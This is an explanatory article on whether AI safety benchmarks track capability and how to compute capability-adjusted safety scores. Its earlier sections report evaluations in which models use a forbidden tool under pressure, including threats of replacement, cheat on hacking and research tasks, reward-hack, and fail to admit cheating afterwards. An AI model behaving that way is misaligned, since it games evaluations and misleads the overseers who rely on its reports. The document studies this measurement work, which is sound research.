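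The safe tool never works. Every correct call returns an error and an explanation that the fault is in the underlying system, not in the agent's actions. The agent then receives up to twelve messages of increasing urgency, which may, for example, threaten to replace it or tell it that the company is losing money or that nobody is checking its actions. With six kinds of pressure, there are 5,874 tests in all. The score is the percentage of tests in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point, averaged over four areas of risk.

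Before any pressure, the twelve models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of tests on average. With the full series of messages, the average rose to 46.9%, and individual models ranged from 10.5% (OpenAI's o3) to 79.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). When asked directly, the models said in over 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the tool, so a test of knowledge of the rules would have missed almost all of these differences.

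The Pearson correlation with LMArena ratings was about 0.10 in magnitude, but its sign is unclear. The main text reports a weak positive correlation between capability and safety, defined as 100 minus the unsafe score, while a figure caption reports the same positive correlation between capability and the unsafe score itself. These can't both be right, because reversing the scale reverses the sign. Either way, the correlation accounts for only about 1% of the variance.

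A correlation this small across all the models can also hide relationships within individual developers' ranges, because opposite differences can cancel out. Llama 3.1 70B used the forbidden tool less often than the 8B version (55.4% against 66.5%), and o3 used it less often than the smaller o3-mini (33.2%). But Gemini 2.5 Pro used it more often than the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash (68.0%).

Changing the harmful tool's name had a larger effect than most of these differences. Giving it a harmless-sounding name, while keeping its function and the warnings the same, raised o4-mini's rate from 15.8% to 59.3% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 12.2% to 47.1%. Some of the apparent restraint was therefore a reaction to the tool's alarming name. A model that looks safe on the standard version may be much less safe with tools whose names don't suggest harm.

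### Cheating

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of models that broke the rules during tests of their hacking skills. Models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system, which they could attack only within limits. AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer that runs the test. An automated monitor reviewed each model's reasoning and actions for cheating attempts, whether or not they succeeded.

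All five models attempted to cheat, at rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that training details, including alignment training, substantially shape this behaviour. The monitor may have missed some attempts, so the true rates could be higher.

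The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model, so differences of two or three percentage points could easily be due to chance. The difference between developers is more convincing, with cheating rates averaging about 13% for OpenAI's models and 8% for Anthropic's. This difference fits AISI's emphasis on training, but with only five models from two developers, a moderate relationship between cheating and capability could still go unnoticed.

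A review by NIST, the US standards agency, gives a slightly different impression. NIST reviewed transcripts from 40 hacking tasks in a benchmark called Cybench. Three solutions by GPT-5 and one by o3 relied on answers found online, and the reviewers identified no such cases among the other models, which included Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. This looks more like something that stronger models do. But the review counted only successful uses of online answers, and finding and using a published solution takes some ability. AISI also counted failed attempts, so its measure depends less on skill. NIST's counts are also very small, and the models had different numbers of attempts.

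Phan and colleagues cover a wider range of work, with tasks in ten categories that include mathematical research, protein design, board games and software repair. Apart from the sycophancy questions, each task asks the agent to work independently but gives it a way to avoid doing so. In one, the agent must use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. The agent is counted as cheating if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices the clue.

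Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47% and GPT-6 Sol at 71.9%. Rates also varied widely between tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of the categories but did so in 62% of the mathematics runs. GPT-6 Sol cheated in none of the software tasks but in every run of four other categories. In the chess task, cheating fell sharply when one sentence in the instructions was changed to make clear that the agent should demonstrate its own ability against other players.

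Ren and Hendrycks worked on both *CheatBench* and the 2024 study, but the main table in *CheatBench* gives only cheating rates, without a capability score for each model. Capability alone does not easily explain the spread in cheating rates, since all nine models are recent and come from leading developers. Phan and colleagues report that earlier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less on matched tasks even when they found an opportunity. This matters because a weaker model might otherwise appear honest only because it never noticed the answer key. Newer models have also had more training that rewards them for completing tasks, so their higher rates may come from this training rather than from capability itself.

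Gray Swan's tracker found a similar divide in reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task properly. Across 25 scenarios, iAfrica reported rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The last three models also appear in *CheatBench*, where Opus 5.5 was again far below the other two, although Grok and Gemini were in the opposite order. This large difference appears in two separate sets of tasks, so it is more likely to reflect a real tendency. As reported, though, the tracker's results also include only rates, not their correlation with capability.

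Evaluators can also use cheating to test honesty, by asking a model afterwards what it did. In AISI's tests, models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some denials may have been honest, because the model had misunderstood the rules.

### Knowledge and propensity

The contrast between ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI suggests that safety benchmarks track capability when they test what a model knows, but not when they test its propensities (what it tends to do). Ren and colleagues raise this as a possible distinction, and several results fit it. GPQA and QuALITY test knowledge and understanding, and scores on both rise with capability. PropensityBench results and AISI's cheating rates concern behaviour and show little or no relationship with capability. WMDP fits the rule if it is about the strength of the correlation, but not if "tracking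 capability" means that safety improves as capability does.

Some tests of behaviour also track capability. The clearest example from 2024 is sycophancy, on which more capable models did worse, with a correlation of −66.8%. TruthfulQA was designed to reveal a tendency to repeat falsehoods, but its scores had a correlation of 81.2% with capability. Winogender tests for stereotyping, but it requires enough grammar that its correlation was 75.6%. The newer *LPS-Bench* judges agents entirely by what they do, and safety still generally rose with instruction-following. Wang and colleagues' 2026 audit found that tests of agent behaviour often give conflicting results about which models are safe.

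Ren and colleagues themselves warn against relying on the rule. They write that a test of ethical propensities may still measure capability, and that the only way to find out is to calculate the correlation. They say such intuitive distinctions "should never be relied upon or taken seriously", especially without empirical testing.

Whether a safety benchmark tracks capability may depend partly on how much skill the safe and unsafe outcomes require. In *PropensityBench*, an agent can use either tool with little difficulty, and the correlation with capability is close to zero. In *LPS-Bench*, the agent often has to notice a hidden danger before it can avoid it, which favours stronger models. With sycophancy, a model must first recognise which answer the user would like, so greater ability could make the bad outcome more likely. Skill requirements explain some of the exceptions, but they don't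 account for what developers do in training. Resistance to prompt injection rose from 37.3% to 98.5% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which no one could have predicted from the design of the test.

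## How a capability-adjusted safety score is calculated

A capability correlation describes a benchmark. To judge a particular model, an analyst needs its residual, which Naver's figures have already illustrated. The usual method is to fit a straight line to a panel of models:

S*ᵢ* = *a* + *b*C*ᵢ* + *e*ᵢ

Here S*ᵢ* is the safety score of model *i*, C*ᵢ* is its capability score, and *e*ᵢ is the part of the safety score that the line leaves unexplained. Least squares, the standard fitting method, gives

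*b* = Σ(C*ᵢ* − mean C)(S*ᵢ* − mean S) / Σ(C*ᵢ* − mean C)²

*a* = mean S − *b* × mean C

The adjusted score is then the residual:

*e*ᵢ = S*ᵢ* − (*a* + *b*C*ᵢ*)

The result depends heavily on which measure of capability stands for C, but the example below takes that measure as given.

### An example with six models

Suppose five models have capability scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and safety scores of 50, 62, 58, 74 and 76. The means are 3 for capability and 64 for safety. The numerator of *b* is 64 and the denominator is 10, so *b* is 6.4, which means each extra point of capability goes with 6.4 extra points of safety. *a* is then 64 − 6.4 × 3, or 44.8.

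| Model | Capability | Safety | Predicted safety | Residual, five models | Residual, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 51.2 | −1.2 | −3.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 62 | 57.6 | +4.4 | +3.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 58 | 64.0 | −6.0 | −4.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 74 | 70.4 | +3.6 | +6.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 76 | 76.8 | −0.8 | +4.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 70 | – | – | −6.3 |

Model 5 has the highest safety score of the first five, but the line predicts a slightly higher score for a model of its capability, so its residual is negative. Model 2 is the second least capable and ranks first on the adjusted score.

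Now a sixth model comes out, with a capability of 6 and a safety score of only 70. It pulls the upper end of the line down, and the new line is about 49.2 + 4.5C. Although none of the earlier models has changed or been retested, model 5's residual rises from −0.8 to +4.2, and model 4 replaces model 2 in first place.

A residual therefore depends on which models are in the panel. A developer could improve its own adjusted score by getting capable models with poor safety scores into the comparison. Residuals from a least-squares line also always add up to zero. If every model's safety score rose by ten points, the intercept *a* would rise by ten and the adjusted scores would stay the same, so adjusted scores can't be used to measure the field's overall progress.

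One solution is to keep the line fitted to earlier models and measure new models against it. Against the original five-model line, model 6 has a residual of −13.2, about twice the −6.3 it gets when it is included in the fit. Model 5 stays at −0.8. The analyst must then choose which models define the baseline, a question that image recognition researchers have argued over for years.

### Scores near the ceiling

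A straight line has no upper limit, so in the five-model example it predicts a safety score of 102.4 for a model with a capability of 9, which is impossible if the score is a percentage. Even when the predicted score is below 100, strong models may score below the line only because they have little room left to improve.

The usual remedy is to transform the scores before fitting the line. The logit of a score *x*, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

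logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

The logit stretches the scale near both ends. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the logit, while going from 90% to 95%, which halves the error rate, adds 0.75. For the five invented models, fitting the line on this scale and converting the predictions back to percentages gives residuals of −0.7, +4.2, −6.6, +3.1 and −0.4. These are close to the original residuals because all five scores are far from the ceiling. But the predicted score at a capability of 9 is now 91%.

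In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used the probit, a similar transformation based on the normal distribution. They point out that a quantity confined between 0 and 1 can follow a straight line only over a limited range. Straight lines fit their image-classifier data substantially more closely after either transformation.

The logit is infinite at exactly 0% or 100%. It also treats 0% as the floor, although guessing on a four-option test earns about 25%. No transformation can separate models that all get nearly everything right.

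On some tests, the relationship between score and general capability also has a bend that no standard transformation removes. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one model, a ResNet-50, had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ordinary accuracy than that ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point of ordinary accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A, so they had to fit separate lines on either side of the bend. A safety benchmark built from questions that one earlier model got wrong could produce the same shape, and a single line fitted to it would give misleading residuals.

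### Adjusting ranks instead of scores

An analyst can also avoid the problem of scale by replacing every score with its rank. The five models have safety ranks of 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5, where 1 is the lowest score. The fitted line is 0.3 + 0.9 × capability rank, and the residuals are −0.2, +0.9, −1.0, +0.1 and +0.2. Model 5 is now slightly above the line and ahead of model 4, because ranks don't reflect how many points separate the models.

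The more common use of ranks is to find out whether two tests still agree after removing capability from both. This is the partial Spearman correlation. Wang and colleagues calculate it in three steps:

1. Rank the models on both tests and on capability, giving tied models the average of their ranks.
2. Fit a line that predicts each test's ranks from the capability ranks, and keep the residuals.
3. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two sets of residuals.

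Suppose a second safety test ranks the five models exactly by capability, except that it swaps the two weakest. Its Spearman correlation with the first test is 0.7 before the adjustment and −0.3 after it. The apparent agreement arose only because both tests followed capability, and their deviations from the capability ranking tended to be in opposite directions.

Many textbooks give a shortcut that needs only the three ordinary rank correlations. For tests X and Y and capability C it is

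partial correlation = (*r*XY − *r*XC × *r*YC) / √((1 − *r*XC²)(1 − *r*YC²))

Here the formula gives (0.7 − 0.9 × 0.9) / 0.19, or −0.58. The two figures differ because the formula uses the size of the residuals, while Wang and colleagues rank them again. With only five models, neither figure means much, but a paper that reports a partial correlation should state which version it used.

Wang and colleagues used partial correlations to examine what agent safety tests add to a measure of knowledge that combines MMLU and GPQA. The knowledge measure had a correlation of 0.60 with success on a set of simulated retail tasks. After adjusting for knowledge, they found no significant correlation between task success and any of the three safety tests they could compare on most of their models. The largest of these correlations was 0.23 in absolute value. However, AgentHarm still had a correlation of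 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on a separate set of forbidden prompts after the adjustment. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the two tests measure something in common, since both score compliance with harmful requests, and not as evidence of general safety. A partial correlation describes a pair of tests and does not give any individual model an adjusted score.

### Effective robustness in image recognition

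Researchers in image recognition have published adjusted scores for individual models since at least 2018. That year, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* defined relative corruption error, which counts only the additional errors a model makes when images are damaged. AlexNet is the only other model in the calculation, so the score does not depend on a panel. In effect, it assumes a slope of one, meaning that each extra point of error on clean images should add one point on damaged images.

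Relative corruption error rose from 100 for AlexNet to 105.0 for ResNet-50, which is the slight decline in robustness that Hendrycks and Dietterich found. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% compared with 23.9%) but had a lower relative corruption error of 92.8, and the larger ResNeXt-101 reached 80.1. The adjustment therefore separated designs that had become more robust from those that had only become more accurate.

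A slope of one is a strong assumption, though. Taori and colleagues describe two hypothetical models, one whose accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary images to 75% on a harder set, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is better on both sets but loses 14 points instead of 5. To know whether 14 points is a lot, one needs to know how much a typical model with 90% accuracy loses. Taori and colleagues estimated this from data and defined

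effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the ordinary test)

A shifted test contains images that differ systematically from the model's training images. The baseline, β, is the model's accuracy on the shifted test as predicted from its ordinary accuracy. Subtracting β from the model's actual accuracy on the shifted test gives the same kind of residual as before, with robustness in place of safety and ordinary accuracy in place of capability.

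The baseline is a line fitted on the logit scale to only the 78 "standard" models, which were trained on the usual ImageNet images without any special robustness technique. Models that used such a technique therefore could not shift the line they were judged against. This would be hard to copy for language models, because nearly every chat model has had some safety training. Base models have had less, but they differ from chat models in many other ways.

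The baseline fitted very well on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected to reproduce the original test. Ordinary accuracy explained almost all of the variation among standard models on this set. The testbed also included 86 models trained or modified with robustness techniques, which brought little or no benefit on the new photographs. Much of the field's apparent progress on artificial tests had not carried over to natural photographs. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with accuracy on artificially damaged images and −0.05 with resistance to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause errors.

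The main exception was training on far more data, but the gains were small and inconsistent. EfficientNet-L2, which was also trained on 300 million images held by Google, scored 1.1 points above its predicted accuracy, losing 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. Another model trained on the same images scored 0.2 points below its predicted accuracy.

Taori and colleagues list the effective robustness of each model, and their list also shows that a poor model can have a good residual. A ResNet-50 trained with blurred images recognises only 31.9% of ordinary ones, but its effective robustness is 1.3, higher than that of EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate model in the list at 88.3%.

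For this reason they added a second measure, relative robustness, which is the treated model's accuracy on the shifted test minus the untreated model's. A useful technique should improve both measures. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand such attacks, often did not. On a test of whether models recognise an object consistently across neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points, so they did worse on the shifted test than the untreated model. A safety technique that makes a model much less capable could likewise raise the model's residual while lowering its actual safety score.

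### Models trained on different data

Effective robustness assumes that one line describes all ordinary models. Miller and colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 image models, from old statistical methods to large neural networks. They list ten pairs of ordinary and shifted tests as having precise linear trends, and in eight of these the line explained over 97% of the variance. Changing a model's size, settings or length of training moved it along the line but not off it.

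There were also clear exceptions. On photographs from wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on the wildlife photographs. On images of breast tissue from different hospitals, the points hardly formed a line. Models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to 95% at a new one. A residual from a line through such points would be of very little use. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that mislabelled data combined with irrelevant features can even make the line slope downwards, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on the shifted test.

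The most damaging criticism concerns models that learned from different data, such as CLIP, for which researchers had reported large gains in effective robustness. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. The YFCC models seemed more robust when they used ImageNet as the ordinary test, but the result reversed when they built the ordinary test from YFCC images. In both cases the unfamiliar ordinary test lowered a model's predicted score, which made its residual look better.

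Shi and colleagues therefore predicted shifted accuracy from both ordinary tests together:

logit(predicted accuracy) = *w*₁ logit(accuracy on test 1) + *w*₂ logit(accuracy on test 2) + *b*

The average advantage fell from 2.6 points to 0.8 for the YFCC models, and from 6.0 points to zero for models trained on LAION, a larger collection of captioned web images.

Part of this drop is automatic, because adding a second predictor never worsens the equation's fit to the models used to fit it. But the advantage also shrank for models that were not used in the fit. Two public CLIP models trained on LAION averaged 22.6 points above the old baseline but only 1.3 above the new one, although they were still 7.5 points above it on ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

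In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) investigated why CLIP does well on renditions. They trained a classifier to tell natural photographs from renditions and applied it to a version of LAION with about 200 million images. At least 7.9% of these were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet. CLIP models trained only on the natural photographs did noticeably worse on renditions, so a good part of CLIP's apparent robustness to unfamiliar images came from having seen many images of the same type. Taori and colleagues had warned in 2020 that larger training sets might contain renditions.

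The same thing could easily happen with safety scores. A model fine-tuned on data that resembles a safety benchmark's questions would get a high residual, even if it behaved no better elsewhere. The correction by Shi and colleagues requires full knowledge of each model's training data, and they note that it does not directly apply to models whose data is private. That rules out most leading language models. Analysts can at least avoid mixing models with obviously different training histories, as Ren and colleagues did when they calculated correlations separately for base and chat models.

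### Reporting the uncertainty

A published residual should come with the raw score, the list of models in the panel, the equation of the fitted line and a measure of how well it fits, so that readers can recalculate the residual when new models appear. It also needs an error range, because both the model's score and the fitted line are uncertain.

The error in the score depends on the number of questions. A score of 76% on a 500-question test has a 95% margin of error of about ±3.7 points from sampling alone. In the example, models 2 and 4 had residuals of +4.4 and +3.6, which are too close to establish which was really higher with a test of that length.

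The fitted line is often less accurate when the panel is small. For the five invented models, the usual 95% interval for the slope is about 1.5 to 11.3, and the predicted score at a capability of 5 could be off by 12 points in either direction. Each model also pulls the line towards itself, which shrinks its own residual. Leaving model 5 out of the fit changes its residual from −0.8 to −2.0.

Taori and colleagues showed both kinds of error. They gave each model's accuracy an interval based on the number of test images, and they estimated the uncertainty of the line with a bootstrap. They drew a new panel at random from the existing models, allowing repeats, and fitted the line again. They did this 1,000 times and shaded the region that contained 95% of the lines. An analyst can put an interval on a model's residual by recording it in each repetition, ideally drawing the test questions at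 random as well.

An ordinary bootstrap treats models as independent, but models from the same developer often share training data and methods. Wang and colleagues therefore also resampled whole developers, which gave a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97 for their adjusted correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks. To test their adjusted correlations, they also shuffled one set of residuals 99,999 times and counted how often the shuffled data produced a correlation as strong as the real one. None of these methods shows how the results would change if the panel included types of model it lacks, so it also helps to report how much the residuals change when a different set of models is used to fit the line.

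## Choosing the measure of capability to control for

Analysts who adjust a safety score for capability can choose from at least six capability measures, and the choice can change which model looks safest. Suppose a different capability test swaps the scores of models 3 and 4 in the earlier five-model example. The slope falls from 6.4 to 4.8, and model 4's residual rises from +3.6 to +10.0, which puts it ahead of model 2. Model 5 moves from below the line (−0.8) to above it (+2.4), although its scores haven't changed.

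| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Models that have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exam, such as MMLU | Knowledge | Planning, tool use, differences among the strongest models | Most, though testing conditions vary |
| Principal component of several tests | What those tests have in common | Skills outside the tests | Models with a score on every test |
| Training compute | Size of the training run | Better data and methods | Mostly open models |
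| Epoch Capabilities Index | Broad ability across dozens of tests | Specialised skills | Models with scores on at least four of its tests, mainly leading ones |
| Human-preference rating, such as Chatbot Arena | How often people prefer a model's answers | Skills that voters can't judge | Models that the public has voted on |
| Ability at the safety test's own task | The skill that the test demands | General ability | Models that the evaluator tests directly |

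### Exams and compute

A single exam is the easiest covariate to use, but two reasonable exams can give different adjustments. In their audit of agent tests, Wang and colleagues found that R-Judge balanced accuracy, which weights harmful and harmless records equally, had a rank correlation of 0.71 with MMLU but only 0.49 with GPQA. MMLU accounts for about half of the variance in R-Judge ranks and GPQA for about a quarter, so adjusting for MMLU would remove about twice as much of it. Both exams also leave out tool use and planning, which agents need.

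A principal component of several benchmark scores depends less on the peculiarities of any one benchmark, but every model needs a score on all of them. This is hard to arrange when the models span a long period, because newer models get almost everything right on the old benchmarks, while the new benchmarks are so hard that older models get almost nothing right.

Training compute avoids exams altogether. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that it predicts general ability very well within a family of models that share a training method. They write the relationship as

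ability = θ × log(compute) + ν

where θ and ν differ from family to family. A single line through all families ignores these differences. If safety scores rise with ability, a family that gets more ability out of its compute will look safer than it is.

Newer families usually get more out of their compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year, though their estimates range from no change to fiftyfold. At the central rate, a model trained two years later on the same compute would perform as if it had 36 times as much. Compute figures are also much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, according to a reply under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI.

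### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compares models that have taken different tests, using the method that Ho and colleagues describe. They assume that each model *m* has a single capability C, and that each benchmark *b* has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α*b*(C*m* − D*b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores for each model.

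Some known weaknesses of the index would bias adjusted safety scores in predictable directions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, notes that models specialised in medicine, law or education generally get low ECI scores. On a safety test where scores rise with capability, the fitted line would predict too low a score for these models, so their residuals would be too high. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, this would raise those models' ECI scores and lower their residuals.

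The index also uses a model's best result on each benchmark across settings such as the amount of reasoning, but a safety evaluator may have tested the same model at a lower setting. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's value can change without anyone retesting it. A published adjustment should therefore give the date of the ECI data.

### Chatbot Arena as safety test and capability measure

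Ren and colleagues counted Chatbot Arena as an alignment benchmark that tracks capability. *PropensityBench* uses the same ratings to measure capability. Its propensity results barely correlated with the ratings, so it describes capability as "largely decoupled" from propensity. If the ratings do measure capability, stronger models were about as likely as weaker ones to use the forbidden tool. But if they measure alignment, the weak correlation means that two safety tests disagree, and we learn almost nothing about capability from it.

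There is good evidence that Arena ratings track capability among widely differing models. *Frontier Lag* found a Pearson correlation of 0.934 between the ratings and the ECI across 53 models. Ren and colleagues found a lower correlation of 62.1% between the ratings and their own capability score, perhaps partly because they used a narrower range of models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* points out that models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test, which raises the correlation. The twelve models in *PropensityBench* are fairly close in age, so the ratings may measure their capability less well than 0.934 suggests.

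The scale of the ratings is also hard to interpret. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that such a gap describes the chance of winning rather than an amount of ability. A straight-line prediction of safety from the ratings therefore needs to be checked against the data.

### Covariates that contain safety or have reached their ceiling

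Arena voters may also reward behaviour that a safety test penalises. If people prefer answers that agree with them, sycophantic models will get higher ratings, so the ratings will partly measure sycophancy.

Suppose that capability T and a safety property P are unrelated, each with variance 1, and that a test score is their sum, S = T + P. Adjusting for T leaves exactly P, as it should. But suppose the covariate also contains half of the safety property, so that C = T + 0.5P. The fitted slope is then

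*b* = cov(S, C) / var(C) = (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.25) = 1.2

and the adjusted score is

S − 1.2C = 0.4P − 0.2T

A model that is really one point safer gets credit for only 0.4 points, and the adjustment slightly penalises capability. A rating that rewards flattery causes the opposite problem, because it falls as the safety property rises. With C = T − 0.5P, the slope is 0.4 and the adjusted score is 1.2P + 0.6T, so more than half of the capability effect remains.

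Some capability scores include tests that other researchers use to measure safety. Ruan and colleagues included TruthfulQA among the eight benchmarks in their score. The ECI includes GPQA, which Ren and colleagues classify as a test for scalable oversight. Adjusting GPQA scores for the ECI would therefore mean controlling for a measure calculated partly from GPQA scores.

A covariate also fails if the strong models all score near its maximum. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of Winogrande at 0 and its slope at 1, and estimate capabilities of 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.51 for o3 and 2.65 for GPT-5. Their formula predicts Winogrande scores of about 83%, 92.5% and 93.4%. At the pace they estimate, o3 and GPT-5 are about three months of progress apart, but their predicted scores differ by less than one point. The difference would be 3.5 points on a test with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.5.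 An analyst who adjusted for Winogrande would predict nearly the same safety score for both models, and most of the effect of their difference in capability would remain in the residuals.

### Measurement error

Even a covariate with no safety content and no ceiling measures capability imperfectly. Its reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from true capability. Suppose that safety is nothing but capability, so that S = T with variance 1. An ideal adjustment would leave nothing. But the analyst has only an imperfect capability score, C = T + E, where E is random error. If its reliability is 0.8, its variance is 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, of which 0.25 is error. The slope is

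*b* = cov(T, C) / var(C) = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8

and the residual is

*e* = T − 0.8(T + E) = 0.2T − 0.8E

Its variance, and its correlation with true capability, are

var(*e*) = 0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.20

corr(*e*, T) = 0.2 / √0.20 = 0.45

The adjusted score keeps 20% of the original variance, although there is no separate safety property for it to measure. If two models are two standard deviations apart in true capability, the stronger model's adjusted score will be 0.4 higher on average, which is nearly one standard deviation of the adjusted scores, so it will look safer. A model that was lucky on the capability tests will look less safe. For any reliability λ, the residual keeps 1 − λ of the variance and has a correlation of √(1 − λ) with true capability.

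The average correlation of 0.675 between the twelve capability tests of Ren and colleagues gives a rough idea of real reliabilities. If what the tests have in common is true capability and everything else is error, a single test has a reliability of about 0.675. A standard formula for the average of twelve such tests gives

12 × 0.675 / (1 + 11 × 0.675) = 0.96

Adjusting for one test would then leave 32.5% of the variance and a correlation of 0.57 with true capability. Adjusting for the average of all twelve would leave about 4% and a correlation of 0.20. This is a strong reason to prefer a composite score, although 0.96 is probably too high because the calculation leaves out the error that arises if all twelve tests omit the same skill, such as tool use.

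*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows how often such errors lead to false findings. Its main example is the link between ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. In 120 simulated observations, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. The spurious link remained in 92% of 10,000 repeats of the simulation.

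Larger samples make this problem worse because they make the association left by the faulty adjustment easier to detect. With a reliability of 0.8 and an intended false positive rate of 5%, the actual rate was 7% in a case with 30 observations and 25% in one with 30,000, even though the underlying correlations were weaker in the larger case. A panel of 30 models may therefore produce few additional false positives, though the rate rises when capability and safety are more strongly correlated than the 0.6 assumed in the smaller case. The faulty adjustment can still distort rankings of individual models in a small panel, because every residual contains some capability.

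An analyst who knows the reliability can correct the slope by dividing it by the reliability. In the example this gives 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, and the adjusted score becomes S − C = −E, which no longer depends on capability, so stronger models lose their systematic advantage. But the variance of the error in the score rises from 0.16 to 0.25, which makes individual scores noisier. Westfall and Yarkoni point to structural equation models, which build measurement error into the estimate but require assumptions of their own.

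### How many dimensions capability has

All these calculations treat capability as a single quantity, which is roughly accurate for many collections of tests. Ruan and colleagues analysed 77 base models from 21 families and found that the first principal component captured nearly 80% of the variance in test scores, and the first three together captured about 97%. The first component was an average of all the tests, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mostly reflected programming.

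Other studies differ on the number of dimensions. Ruan and colleagues cite Ilić, who found that one factor explained 85% of performance on two leaderboards, and Burnell and colleagues, who found that three factors explained 82% of the variation on another set of tests. The *ADELE technical blog* links such differences partly to the difficulty of putting together tests that cover all the relevant abilities.

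In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed newer benchmarks and found that the first component captured only about half of the variance. The second component was barely larger than random data would be expected to produce. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the bottom five were all from OpenAI.

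Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in individual benchmarks. Claude models score higher than their overall capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, while Gemini models do so on GeoBench, which uses images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, extends the ECI to four skills. The single-score ECI still fits most benchmarks well. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and the benchmarks that go into it, but the correlations range from 0.46 to 0.96.

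A second dimension can distort an adjustment that uses only one number. Suppose a safety score is

S = *a* + *b*₁G + *b*₂K + *u*

where G is general ability, K is a second skill unrelated to it, and *u* is real safety. Adjusting for G alone leaves *b*₂K + *u*. If K is skill at operating software and each standard deviation adds five points on a test of agents, then a model 1.5 standard deviations above average gets 7.5 points of apparent safety. Because developers specialise, this could easily look like a difference in how seriously companies take safety.

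Adding K as a second covariate removes this error but may create another. Claudiness largely separates Anthropic's models from OpenAI's, so adjusting for it would also remove much of any real difference in safety between the two companies. When both skill and safety work differ by company, their effects are hard to separate. The second covariate also requires estimating another slope from the same small panel.

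### A procedure for choosing a covariate

For most safety tests, it makes sense to choose in this order:

1. List the skills that a model needs for a safe result, and choose a covariate that covers them. For a test of agents, it should include agent tasks as well as exams.
2. Check whether the covariate includes the safety test itself or rewards the behaviour in question. If so, remove that part or choose another covariate.
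3. Look at how the covariate spreads out the strongest models. If they are all close to the maximum, use a harder test.
4. Prefer a composite of several tests, estimate its reliability, and report how much capability the residual would still contain.
5. Choose the main covariate before seeing the adjusted scores, then repeat the calculation with the others.

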